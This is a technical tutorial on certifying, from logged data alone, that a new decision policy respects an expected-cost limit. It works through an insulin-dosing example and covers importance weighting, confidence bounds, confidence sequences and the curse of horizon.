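# Certifying that a new policy respects a cost limit using only logged data

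## What a certificate from logged data claims

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one decision rule would perform using only records of how a different rule performed. Hospitals, advertisers and operators of software agents keep such records, and sometimes want to replace the rule that produced them. Trying out the new rule is risky, because a bad dosing rule injures patients during the trial and a bad advertising rule loses money. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a method that uses the old records to compute a lower bound on the new rule's expected performance, at a confidence level the user picks. The same approach can give an upper bound on the new rule's expected cost. If that bound is within an agreed limit, the operator can certify, at the chosen confidence level, that the rule's expected cost is too.

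### Episodes, policies and the constrained problem

An episode is one complete run of decisions, such as a patient's treatment from admission to discharge. The number of decisions in the episode is its horizon. At each step the decision-maker faces a situation, takes an action, and receives a reward and a cost. The reward is a recorded number that measures what the operator wants, and the cost is one that measures what the operator wants to avoid. A policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each situation s. If a policy always takes the same action in the same situation, these probabilities are all 0 or 1.

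Chance enters through the policy's own draws and again through whatever the world does in response, so the total cost varies from one episode to the next even while the policy stays fixed. What characterizes the policy is the average over all the episodes it might produce. Write R(π) for its expected total reward and C(π) for its expected total cost. The constrained decision problem is then:

maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ L,

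where L is the cost limit. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, pose the problem this way for offline reinforcement learning, where a program must learn a policy from a fixed set of records and cannot collect more. A certificate concerns the constraint alone. The policy may come from any source, and it may be a poor maximizer of reward; the only question is whether C(π) ≤ L.

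Setting a limit on cost avoids having to decide how much reward a unit of cost is worth. That decision is necessary if one instead subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and maximizes the difference. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) argue that users can seldom make it without further data analysis, whereas a limit is in units they already understand. They also tested a penalty on insulin dosing in a simulator of human metabolism. Over 200 trials, an algorithm whose objective penalized low blood sugar still often proposed dosing rules that made low blood sugar more common. Their own algorithm proposed a change only after a statistical test against the existing rule, and it never made low blood sugar more common in any trial.

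A certificate for a new policy, called the target policy, is based on a logged dataset D of n episodes in which a different policy, the behavior policy, made all the decisions. For each decision, the log records the situation, the action, the reward, the cost, and the probability with which the behavior policy chose that action.

### A dosing rule

People with type 1 diabetes inject a "bolus" of insulin just before a meal to counteract the rise in blood sugar from eating. Too much insulin pushes blood sugar too low, and the Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a tutorial on dosing software, lists consequences ranging from palpitations, sweating and hunger to confusion, coma and death.

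Suppose a computer rule randomly picks a standard or high dose before a meal. Each episode has a single decision, so the horizon is 1. The cost is 1 if a low-blood-sugar event follows and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the probability of an event. The operator wants to use the high dose more often because it better controls the rise in blood sugar after meals, but will not accept an expected cost above 0.06.

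| | Standard dose | High dose | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an event | 2% | 8% | |
| Behavior policy chooses it with probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.032 |
| Target policy chooses it with probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The last column can be calculated from the others. It is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.032 for the behavior policy and 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.05 for the target policy, so the target policy respects the limit of 0.06. With these event rates, any policy that picks the high dose more than two-thirds of the time exceeds the limit.

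The operator doesn't know any of the event rates and has only a log of 10,000 episodes, with about 8,000 standard doses, about 2,000 high ones, and some 160 events in each group. The raw average cost in this log is about 0.032, which estimates the behavior policy's cost. Using it as the target policy's cost would underestimate that cost by more than a third.

### Estimate, bound, certificate and proof

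An estimate of the target's cost is a single number, the best guess the log supports. In the dosing case, reweighting the events to match the target's mix of doses usually gives an estimate near the true cost of 0.05 with 10,000 episodes, but with 100 episodes the estimate can be far off. Each episode has a 1.6% chance of being a high dose followed by an event, so about one in five 100-episode logs contains no such episode (0.984 to the power 100 is about 0.2). In those logs the high dose looks harmless and the estimate falls to about 0.01, and one cannot detect the error from the estimate alone.

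A confidence bound allows for this kind of luck. For a cost, the operator needs an upper bound, a number U(D) computed from the log that is at or above the true expected cost with probability at least 1 − δ. Much of the literature uses lower bounds on rewards instead, but the logic is the same. Thomas and colleagues give an example from advertising, in a simulator built from a large company's web traffic. The policy in use earned about 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one about 0.086. From 2 million logged episodes they computed a 95% lower bound of 0.077 for the new policy, and from 5 million a bound of 0.0803. The bound rose only because there was more evidence about the same policy. They remark that the first bound, though it already guaranteed an improvement at 95% confidence, might not have justified the expense of switching.

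The procedure certifies the target policy if the bound U(D) is at most L, and otherwise returns "no solution found". If it certifies a policy whose true cost C(π) exceeds L, then U(D) ≤ L < C(π), so the bound is below the true cost, which happens with probability at most δ. A refusal is weak evidence of anything, because the true cost may exceed L or the log may be too small. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a procedure that always refuses satisfies the guarantee trivially, so a useful procedure must also certify good policies often.

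A certificate may apply to the training data rather than to the policy trained on it. Haroon and Fleming use 200 yes-or-no labels, each recording whether an episode went over budget, to certify that at most a quarter of the episodes in a selected training set are unsafe, with δ = 0.1. They then train a policy on that selection and report its measured cost without a bound, so they do not certify that C(π) ≤ L. They are explicit about this difference. Their policies stayed within budget on twelve of fifteen benchmark tasks, while the procedure issued its certificate for the training set on four.

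A proof that harm cannot occur would be stronger than all of these. Control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and thermostats, has methods that guarantee a system will never enter certain regions of its state space. As Thomas explains, these methods typically require detailed knowledge of how the system responds to each action, such as a differential equation or an approximate model with a known margin of error. Logged data alone do not provide such a model. Even with such a model, the proof would be impossible in the dosing example, because both doses sometimes cause an event. The target policy will cause about 500 events over its next 10,000 episodes, and a policy exactly at the limit would cause 600. Thomas and colleagues likewise point out that no policy for real insulin treatment can rule out low blood sugar with certainty. They named their algorithms "Seldonian" after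 Hari Seldon, an Isaac Asimov character who had to rely on probabilities in a world where the Three Laws of Robotics had failed.

### What δ is a probability over

The error probability δ limits the chance, before the data are collected, that the method will produce an invalid bound. It is easy to misread as the chance that a bound already computed is wrong. Thomas describes an executive who asks for a 95% lower bound on a new policy's performance and a researcher who computes 0.8. The researcher may report that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound, meaning that it came from a method that gives a valid bound for at least 95% of the datasets that might have been collected. It would be wrong to report that the policy will achieve at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because the policy's expected performance and the computed bound are both fixed numbers, so the bound either holds or does not.

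The same goes for a cost limit. If the high dose caused events 12% of the time instead of 8%, the target's expected cost would be 0.07, which is over the limit. Suppose a thousand hospitals each ran the same procedure with δ = 0.05 on their own log of 10,000 episodes, all from the same kind of patients under the same behavior policy. Some logs would show too few events by chance, but we should expect at most about 50 of the hospitals to certify the harmful policy. With the event rates in the table, the target is within the limit, so no certificate for it can be false, and the operator's only risk is that the procedure refuses to certify it.

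Since the operator cannot tell which of these worlds is the real one, the guarantee has to hold in all of them. A procedure is sound at level δ if, in every environment where C(π) > L, it certifies π with probability at most δ. *The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) gives a definition of this form for a related question, whether the target policy is better than the one that produced the log. The environments in Wang's definition include those that differ from the true one only in situations the log never reached.

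δ is therefore not the chance that the next patient has an event, which is 5% under the target policy whatever the value of δ. Nor is it the chance that this particular policy breaks the limit, or the share of issued certificates that are false, which can be larger than δ. The word "safe" can also mislead. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) calls a policy safe when the data are sufficient to guarantee its performance at the chosen confidence. Under this definition, a good policy is not safe while the log is too short to support that guarantee, and it becomes safe once enough records are added.

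### The certificate as an argument

The class of environments, however large, contains only those that fit the procedure's assumptions. A certificate is best read as the conclusion of an argument. One step is the calculation that the upper bound from this log is at or below 0.06. The other steps are eight premises about how the log came about and what will happen afterwards.

1. The episodes are independent of one another. If the 10,000 doses went to only 100 patients, events cluster in the same few people, and the log holds less evidence than its length suggests.
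2. The log gives the correct probability for each action. If the rule really chose the high dose less often than the recorded 20%, the reweighting counts high-dose events too lightly and the estimated cost is too low.
3. Every action the target policy might take had some chance of appearing in the log, a condition known as support. If the target also used a triple dose that the behavior policy never gave, the log would contain no evidence about its cost.
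4. There is no unmeasured confounder, that is, nothing missing from the log that influenced both the action and its cost. If nurses quietly kept the high dose from frail patients, the logged 8% describes sturdy patients, and the target policy will do worse than that among the frail.
5. The bound is valid at this sample size. If it relies on an approximation that becomes accurate only with more data, the real error rate may exceed δ.
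6. Someone fixed the target policy before seeing the test data. If the same data also served to pick the policy from many candidates, the winner may owe its low estimate to luck.
7. The deployment environment is like the logged one. If patients, diets or the insulin itself have changed, the certificate describes conditions that no longer exist.
8. The recorded cost captures the harm. If events during sleep go unrecorded, a policy can meet the limit on paper while injuring people at night.

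An operator can ensure that some of these conditions hold. They can settle on a policy before opening the test data and use a bound whose proof covers any sample size. If a random number generator chooses the dose from recorded information alone and stores the probability it used, the action probabilities are known and confounding is ruled out, provided that nobody overrides the generator. The operator can check support by comparing the new policy with the logging policy, action by action.

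Gaps in the logged actions are a particular concern for a cost limit because they can make the estimated cost too low. Thomas and colleagues prove that when the new policy can take actions the logging policy never takes, their weighted estimate of reward is too low on average, because the missing actions contribute nothing to it. Their lower bound on reward therefore remains valid. When the same weighting is applied to cost, the missing actions again contribute nothing, so the estimate treats an untried dose as harmless. An operator who borrows a method designed for reward should therefore know which way it errs. Wang counts every unlogged action of the target policy as if it had earned the worst possible reward; the equivalent for a cost limit is to assign each untried action the highest possible cost.

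No log, however long, can establish the last two premises. One is that the future will resemble the past. Thomas observes that all learning from data has to assume this in some form, and gives the example of bacteria that become resistant to a drug after the records of its success were made. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents a method for training language models, and its safety guarantee likewise assumes that users' prompts after release follow the same distribution as those in training. The other premise concerns the recorded cost. Thomas quotes Norbert Wiener's 1964 warning that a goal-seeking machine gives you "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". Thomas and colleagues concede that their framework does not address harms the user never considered.

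δ covers only bad luck in the draw of the data, not the chance that a premise is false. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that some premise is false and assumes the worst case, in which a false premise always leads to a false certificate. With δ = 0.05, the overall chance of a false certificate is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%. Reducing δ to 0.001 lowers it only to about 10.1%. In Wang's setting, the minimum average number of episodes that any sound procedure needs grows in proportion to log(1/δ), so the same reduction multiplies that minimum by about 2.3. Checking the premises would usually do more good than reducing δ. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of guarantees of this general kind, Steier (2025) advises practitioners to verify a guarantee's assumptions before applying it.

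## Importance weights and confidence bounds on cost

To calculate a certificate, we first use the costs recorded under the behavior policy to estimate the target policy's cost, then add a margin for sampling error.

### Reweighting the log

Importance weighting estimates the target policy's expected cost from episodes logged under the behavior policy. Each episode gets a weight w, the probability of its actions under the target policy divided by their probability under the behavior policy. In the dosing example, the weight is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a high dose and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a standard one. The weighted cost of an episode is X = w × cost, and the estimate is the average of X over the log.

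This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the logs that might have been collected equals the target's true cost. To see why, take one situation s, and write b(a | s) for the behavior policy's probability of action a and m(s, a) for the mean cost of that action. The expected weighted cost is

Σ b(a | s) × [π(a | s) / b(a | s)] × m(s, a) = Σ π(a | s) × m(s, a),

where the sums run over the actions. The behavior policy's probabilities cancel and leave the target's expected cost in that situation. The cancellation requires b(a | s) to be above zero wherever π(a | s) is, which is the support premise. In an episode with several decisions the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. The chances of the world's responses appear in both numerator and denominator, so they cancel too, and nobody needs a model of the environment.

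A log of 10,000 doses has about 160 events in each group, so the estimate is (160 × 2.5 + 160 × 0.625)/10,000 = 0.05, which is the correct value.

Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. The weighted cost of one episode has a variance of 0.104, whereas the plain cost under the target policy would have a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The 10,000 logged episodes therefore give an estimate about as precise as 4,600 episodes run under the target policy would. Practitioners often judge this loss of precision from the weights alone, using the effective sample size, which is n divided by the mean squared weight. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, relate the effective sample size to the distance between the two policies. As the policies move apart, the effective sample size falls, and the variance of the weighted estimate can become infinite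 even if every cost is bounded. In the dosing log the formula gives 6,400, which is too high for this purpose because it ignores the costs, and here the events are most frequent in the episodes with the large weight.

### Three upper bounds from one log

The table gives three classic margins at δ = 0.05, where s is the sample standard deviation of the weighted costs (about 0.322 here) and b is the largest value a weighted cost can take (2.5). The figures assume a log whose average weighted cost is exactly 0.05.

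| Bound | Margin added to the average | Upper bound, 10,000 episodes | Episodes needed to reach 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 1.645 s/√n | 0.055 | 2,800 |
| Empirical Bernstein | s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) | 0.061 | 11,600 |
| Hoeffding | b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) | 0.081 | 94,000 |

With a limit of 0.06, only the Student's t bound is low enough to certify the policy, although all three bounds use the same log and the policy is within the limit. The t bound assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true at any finite sample size. The other two bounds hold at every sample size, provided that the episodes are independent and b is correct. Hoeffding's bound uses only the average and the range, so it must allow for the most variable distribution between 0 and 2.5, which has fifteen times the variance of the actual one. The empirical Bernstein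 bound uses the observed variance, and the range affects only a second term, which shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, and adds only 0.002 in the dosing log.

The bounds would differ slightly with another log of the same size. The empirical Bernstein bound would certify this policy in about four logs out of ten, and the t bound in about nine. An operator who computes all three bounds and reports the lowest will nearly always report the t bound, and so gets only its approximate guarantee.

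### Cutting off the tail

The range was harmless in the dosing example because no weight exceeds 2.5. But weights multiply over an episode, so the largest possible weight can be enormous after twenty decisions. Thomas and colleagues show this on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. They logged 100,000 episodes, with each episode's total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weighted rewards averaged 0.191, and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion.

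Their 95% lower bounds on the new policy's expected reward were −5,831,000 from Hoeffding, −129,703 from empirical Bernstein, 0.055 from Anderson's method and 0.154 from their own. The first two are uninformative because the reward cannot be negative. More data does not quickly make Hoeffding's bound useful. In the advertising simulator, its lower bound on clicks per user never rose above −22 in a test that ran to about 20 million episodes.

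Anderson's bound uses the whole distribution of observed values instead of the range. With probability 1 − δ, the true distribution function is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the observed one at every point. The bound is the lowest average consistent with that band, found by setting the rewards of the top √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) share of episodes to zero. With 100,000 episodes, that share was 0.43%, and setting those rewards to zero lowered the average from 0.191 to 0.055. About 430 episodes had therefore contributed about 70% of the estimate.

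The theorem of Thomas and colleagues caps the large values instead of discarding them. Choose a threshold c and replace each weighted reward X by Y = min(X, c). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected reward ≥ average of Y − s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where s is now the standard deviation of Y. The proof takes two steps. Capping can only lower a mean, so any lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the mean of X. And Y lies between 0 and c, so the empirical Bernstein inequality applies to it with c in place of the enormous b.

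A high threshold brings back the range problem, and a low one discards real reward. In the mountain-car test, the best threshold was about 100. The theorem requires that the threshold c not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the episodes to choose the c predicted to give the highest bound, then compute the bound from the rest. They call this selection scheme ad hoc, but it affects only the bound's tightness, not its validity.

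### Why truncation is unsafe for cost

Capping the importance weights also lowers the mean of the weighted cost. An upper bound on the capped mean may therefore be below the true mean, so a policy that exceeds the cost limit could be certified.

In the harmful variant of the dosing example, the high dose causes events 12% of the time and the target's true cost is 0.07. If the operator caps weighted costs at 1, each high-dose event counts as 1 instead of 2.5, and the capped average is about 0.034. The empirical Bernstein upper bound on that average is about 0.040. The procedure would certify this policy on almost every log of 10,000 episodes, whatever δ the operator chose.

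An upper bound on a policy's mean cost can be found by treating "maximum cost minus cost" as a reward, computing a lower bound on its importance-weighted mean, and subtracting that bound from the maximum cost. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, call this the mirroring trick and trace its use in off-policy evaluation to Thomas and colleagues. Capping the weighted rewards makes the policy look more costly than it is, so the certificate stays valid. Mirroring also assigns the maximum cost to every untried action, because such an action adds nothing to the weighted total reward.

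Mirroring adds variance when costs are rare. In the dosing log, about 97% of episodes have no event and a weighted cost of zero. After mirroring, these episodes contribute 0.625 or 2.5 depending on the dose, so the random mix of doses adds noise. The variance rises from 0.104 to 0.554, and the empirical Bernstein bound rises from 0.061 to about 0.072. Lowering the bound to 0.06 would take around 45,000 episodes.

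An operator who knows the largest weight and finds it tolerable should bound the weighted cost directly, without capping or mirroring. Mirroring is for cases where the largest weight is unknown or too large. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe a trial that gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. For a policy that always gives the treatment, nearly all the nonzero weights are 5, but a bound that depends on the maximum weight must use 1,000.

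### Approximate bounds on skewed data

Student's t gave the most useful answer in the table, so its reliability matters. Thomas and colleagues tested it in their work on policy improvement, using a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail like that of weighted rewards. They drew between 20 and 2,000 values at a time, computed a 95% lower bound on the mean, and repeated this 100,000 times. The truncation bound was never wrong. The t bound was wrong less than 5% of the time in small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. A third method, the BCa bootstrap, stayed near 5% throughout. It draws 2,000 new samples from the data with replacement, measures how much their averages vary, and corrects for bias and skew. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use either approximation "semi-safe" because they rely on a false but reasonable assumption.

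These results are for lower bounds, but a cost limit needs an upper bound. The skew that makes the t lower bound conservative also means that the t upper bound tends to be too low. A sample that happens to miss the rare large values has a low average and a low standard deviation, and both reduce the upper bound.

When a log has only 100 dosing episodes, there is about a one-in-five chance that it contains no high-dose event. Nearly all such logs give a t upper bound below the true cost of 0.05, so the bound fails about 19% of the time instead of 5%. In the harmful variant, the t bound would certify the policy in nearly 9% of logs. The bootstrap doesn't fix this, because resampling a log without high-dose events never produces one. With 10,000 episodes the problem is mostly gone, and the usual correction for skewness puts the t bound's error rate at about 5.8%.

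### Validity without the extra width

Until recently, an operator had to choose between a tight bound with an approximate guarantee and a loose one with an exact guarantee. A bound that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 largely removes the need to choose. For the dosing log, the calculation adds one imaginary episode with the largest possible weighted cost, 2.5. It then averages all 10,001 values using random proportions that sum to one, with every set of proportions equally likely. The upper bound is the 95th percentile of that random average, about 0.056, which is within the limit and almost as low as the t bound.

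Gaffke conjectured that the method was valid at every sample size, and Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues then showed, in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026), that the interval's width converges to that of the normal approximation as the sample grows. In their simulations, it was always the shortest of the valid intervals they compared. They also proved that it can be improved slightly, though not by enough to matter in typical applications. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) provides software that needs only the count of each distinct value, which suits a log with three possible weighted costs. An operator with independent episodes and a known largest weight now has little reason to use Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein for a one-time test.

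The mirrored version, which does not need the largest weight, gives about 0.062 on the dosing log, so it narrowly fails to certify the policy. The episodes must also share the same expected cost. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) notes that when the means differ, the lower bound is guaranteed only for the largest of them. For cost, this means the upper bound is guaranteed to cover only the lowest expected cost in the log, which is of little use if the patients changed partway through.

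Sometimes no largest weight exists, as when doses vary continuously and the target policy spreads them more widely than the behavior policy did. Metelli and colleagues derive a bound that needs only the mean squared weight. Its cost version would give about 0.10 on the dosing log, and its margin grows roughly as 1/√δ, so it is wide at high confidence. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada, 2026) gives much tighter intervals in large samples if the analyst can supply a limit on a slightly higher moment, meaning the average of some power above two of the distance from the mean. These intervals hold at every sample size and approach the width of the normal approximation. The certificate then also depends on the supplied limit, which the analyst cannot confirm from the log.

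### Self-normalized weights

The weighted average can take impossible values. If the log contains only one high dose followed by an event, the estimated event probability is 2.5. Self-normalized weighting divides the total weighted cost by the sum of the weights instead of by n, so the result always lies between the smallest and largest recorded cost. This estimate is biased, but the bias disappears as the log grows. With only one episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is the recorded cost, which on average equals the behavior policy's 0.032 rather than the target's 0.05.

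In large dosing logs, the self-normalized estimate has a variance per episode of about 0.100, hardly better than the 0.104 of ordinary weighting. Its main advantage is that the estimate of "maximum minus cost" is exactly the maximum minus the estimate of cost, so mirroring does not raise the variance to 0.554.

A bound is hard to find because every term shares the same random denominator, so the terms are not independent and the inequalities above do not apply. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) proves a lower bound on reward that holds at any sample size. The bound uses the known behavior policy to simulate how much the weights could have varied. On a synthetic problem with 10,000 records and an effective sample size of 655, it held in all 100 repetitions. An empirical likelihood bound, which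 is valid only in the limit of infinite data, came much closer to the true value but failed more often than it should have when δ was small.

Kuzborskij and colleagues say their approach should in principle give upper bounds too, but the corrected proof assumes that in each situation exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. That assumption fits a classifier choosing among labels but not the dosing problem, where after most meals neither dose would cause an event. The operator therefore cannot use this bound to support the certificate.

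### Checking after every episode

The bounds so far assume a sample size fixed in advance. An operator whose first attempt ends in "no solution found" will want to collect more episodes and try again. Each new attempt is another opportunity to certify a harmful policy by chance, so the overall error probability rises above δ. A confidence sequence solves this problem by giving a bound after each episode, with probability at least 1 − δ that every bound in the sequence is correct. The operator can therefore check the bound at any time and stop once it is low enough.

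Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, build such sequences from an imaginary bet. A skeptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the target's expected cost is 0.06. After each episode the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(0.06 − X),

where X is the weighted cost and λ is the size of the bet, chosen using earlier episodes only and kept small enough that the wealth cannot become negative. If the claim is true, the game is fair and the skeptic expects to gain nothing. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, says that in a fair game of this kind the wealth ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. If the true cost is higher than 0.06, the game is worse than fair and the same limit holds. So once the wealth reaches 20, the operator can reject every cost of 0.06 or more at δ = 0.05, and certify the policy.

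In the dosing example, a bet of λ = 0.08 is close to the best constant choice. Each episode without an event then raises the wealth by about 0.5%, and each high-dose event cuts it by about 20%. The wealth typically reaches 20 after about 7,100 episodes, fewer than the 11,600 that the empirical Bernstein bound needs for a single test. A real operator would need somewhat more than 7,100, because the best bet depends on the unknown event rates.

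This version needs to know the largest weight to keep the wealth positive. If that weight is unknown, the skeptic can bet on mirrored costs, which takes about 33,000 episodes here. Karampatziakis and colleagues also let the skeptic place a second bet, on the fact that the weights average exactly 1. When the largest weight is known, this bet can cancel the noise that mirroring adds, acting as a simple control variate. In their tests on 1,000 simulated sequences of 100,000 records, the error rate approached the permitted 5% from below with the second bet, while the bounds stayed more cautious than necessary without it.

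Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend the method to behavior policies that change as they learn. Their betting intervals were narrower than those from the 2015 truncation theorem in the comparison they plot, even for a sample size fixed in advance. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses their confidence sequences to find the best of several policies.

Karampatziakis and colleagues propose "gated deployment" as the main application. The old policy keeps running and adding to the log, and the new policy takes over only when the confidence sequence shows it to be better. In a test on images of handwritten digits, gated deployment needed 657 records at 99% confidence. An ordinary trial that ran both policies side by side needed 440, but the new policy made 220 of those decisions before anyone had shown it to be safe.

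## Long episodes and the loss of evidence

So far each dosing episode has had a single decision. Now suppose an episode covers 20 meals, about a week of treatment, and its cost is the number of low-blood-sugar events in that week. With the same event rates at every meal, the target policy's expected cost is 20 × 0.05 = 1.0 event, and the limit becomes 20 × 0.06 = 1.2. The log again holds 10,000 episodes.

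### How weights multiply

The weight of an episode is now a product of 20 ratios, each 2.5 for a high dose or 0.625 for a standard one. The mean squared ratio for one decision is 0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.5625. The behavior policy draws each dose independently, so the mean squared weight of an episode is 1.5625 to the power 20, or about 7,500. The effective sample size is therefore 10,000/7,500, or about 1.3 episodes. The largest possible weight, for a week of 20 high doses, is about 91 million, which rules out any bound that depends on the range.

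The evidence is lost because the log contains very few weeks like those the target policy would produce. Ten or more high doses occur in 59% of weeks under the target policy but only 0.26% under the behavior policy, so about 26 logged episodes have to represent more than half of the target's weeks. A typical logged week has four high doses and a weight of about 0.02.

An operator may not notice the problem, because the effective sample size calculated from the weights in the log would usually be between 20 and 200, not 1.3. The true mean squared weight depends mostly on weeks with about 16 high doses, and a log of this size almost never contains such a week.

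If the target policy gave the high dose 25% of the time instead of 50%, the mean squared weight over 20 meals would be only 1.36, and the log would have an effective sample size of about 7,300 episodes.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gave this exponential growth its usual name, the curse of horizon. The paper also shows by example that the error can still grow exponentially with episode length when the weights are self-normalized.

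When episodes are long, the weighted estimate usually understates the cost, so a policy that exceeds the limit can appear safe. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, under standard conditions, the weighted total of almost every episode shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer. The estimate is right on average only because rare episodes have enormous weights. Suppose each episode lasts 60 meals, in the harmful variant where high doses cause events 12% of the time. The target policy then averages 4.2 events against a limit of 3.6, yet the weighted estimate would be below about 1 in roughly two logs out of three. With the Student's t bound, we would certify the policy in most of those logs, but with a bound that is valid at every sample size, we would not certify it.

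### Leaving later decisions out of the weight

Tuesday's dose cannot cause Monday's event, so Monday's cost does not need to be weighted by Tuesday's ratio. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) used this observation in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* to develop per-decision importance sampling, which multiplies the cost at each step by only the ratios up to that step. Later ratios only add noise, and the estimate stays unbiased without them because each one averages exactly 1 under the behavior policy, whatever happened before.

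In the dosing log, per-decision weighting cuts the variance of one episode's weighted cost from about 23,500 to about 1,700. With 10,000 episodes, the standard error falls from 1.5 events to 0.41. This is still too large to show whether the policy respects the limit, because the true cost is only 0.2 events from it. The variance remains high because the costs of the last few meals are still multiplied by nearly all 20 ratios.

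Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that even with this improvement, the variance grows exponentially unless later rewards shrink quickly, either because they become rare or because the operator discounts them. One sufficient condition for slower growth is that the largest single-decision ratio times the discount per step is at most 1. The largest dosing ratio is 2.5, so to meet this condition each meal would have to count for at most 40% as much as the meal before it. An event at the fourth meal would then count for about a sixteenth as much as one at the first, which is unacceptable for patient safety.

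They also found small problems in which per-decision weighting increases the variance. In one two-step example, the variance is 0.12 with whole-episode weights and 0.245 with per-decision weights. This can happen because the weighted rewards at different steps are correlated, and changing the weights can make that correlation less favorable.

### Weighting situations instead of histories

Liu, Tang and colleagues make a more radical change by weighting individual decisions instead of whole histories. Each weight is the product of two target-to-behavior ratios, one for how often the policies visit the state and one for how likely they are to take the logged action there. In their example, the states form a circle, and the behavior policy moves mostly clockwise while the target policy moves mostly counterclockwise, with the same probabilities reversed. If each policy moves in its favored direction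 with probability 0.8, the mean squared weight of a history grows by a factor of 3.25 per step, reaching about 17 billion after 20 steps. The weight of a decision never exceeds 4, because both policies spend equal time in every state and the first ratio is therefore always 1.

The dosing example has the same structure if one meal does not affect the next. Each of the 200,000 logged meals then needs only its own ratio.

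| Weighting | Variance per episode | Standard error, 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole episode | 23,500 | 1.5 |
| Per decision | 1,700 | 0.41 |
| State visits | 2.1 | 0.014 |
| None (running the target policy itself) | 0.95 | 0.010 |

The state-visit ratios are generally unknown. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) estimates them one step at a time for episodes of fixed length. The method starts with the share of episodes that begin in each state. It then reweights the logged moves out of each state by the ratio for one action, which gives an estimate of the target policy's share of visits to each state at the second step. Repeating this carries the estimate to the end of the episode without multiplying ratios across steps. The paper's bound on the mean squared error grows with the cube of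 the horizon instead of exponentially. The bound requires that the behavior policy reach every state the target policy would reach, with a probability that isn't negligible. When there are too many states to estimate the ratios by counting visits, they have to come from a fitted function, and the bound must then cover that function's error.

All of this depends on the recorded state containing everything about the past that affects the future. Suppose insulin lingers, so that a high dose causes an event 6% of the time after a standard dose but 16% after another high dose. Under the behavior policy, the previous dose is high one time in five, so high doses cause events about 8% of the time in the log. Under the target policy, the previous dose is high half the time, so the rate for high doses rises to 11% and the expected cost per meal is 0.065. That gives about 1.27 events a week, which exceeds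 the limit. State-visit weighting that ignores the previous dose would estimate about 1.0, with a standard error near 0.014, and would certify the policy on almost every log.

Whole-episode and per-decision weights avoid this error because they don't rely on the past being irrelevant. The operator can also fix the state by adding the previous dose, but each addition multiplies the number of states and leaves less data for each. In the limiting case, the state is the entire history. Jiang and Li established that no estimator can then avoid exponential growth in general, as Xie and colleagues later noted.

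Sometimes nobody can record the missing part of the state. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (Qiu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber for estimating the long-run effect of late food deliveries on customers. This effect depends on customers' beliefs and preferences, which the company does not observe, so the system estimates only the effect of a very small change in the rate of delays. To do this, it applies one single-decision weight per order to what the customer does over a fixed number of later periods. This is enough if delays are as good as random given the recorded details of the order, and if the effects of delays fade with time.

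This gives the slope of the outcome at the current policy, which helps predict the effect of small changes. In the example with lingering insulin, the slope at the behavior policy is 0.08, which correctly predicts that giving the high dose 25% of the time raises the cost per meal from 0.032 to 0.036. For the target policy, which gives the high dose 50% of the time, the same line predicts a cost of 0.056, below the limit of 0.06, but the true cost is 0.065.

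### When the logging policy has memory

Many policies, such as dialogue agents, choose actions using the whole history. A log from such a policy can be uninformative even if the policy tried every action often, visited every hidden state often, and let later observations reveal which state the system had been in. Zhang and Jiang conjectured this in 2025, and two papers proved it in 2026.

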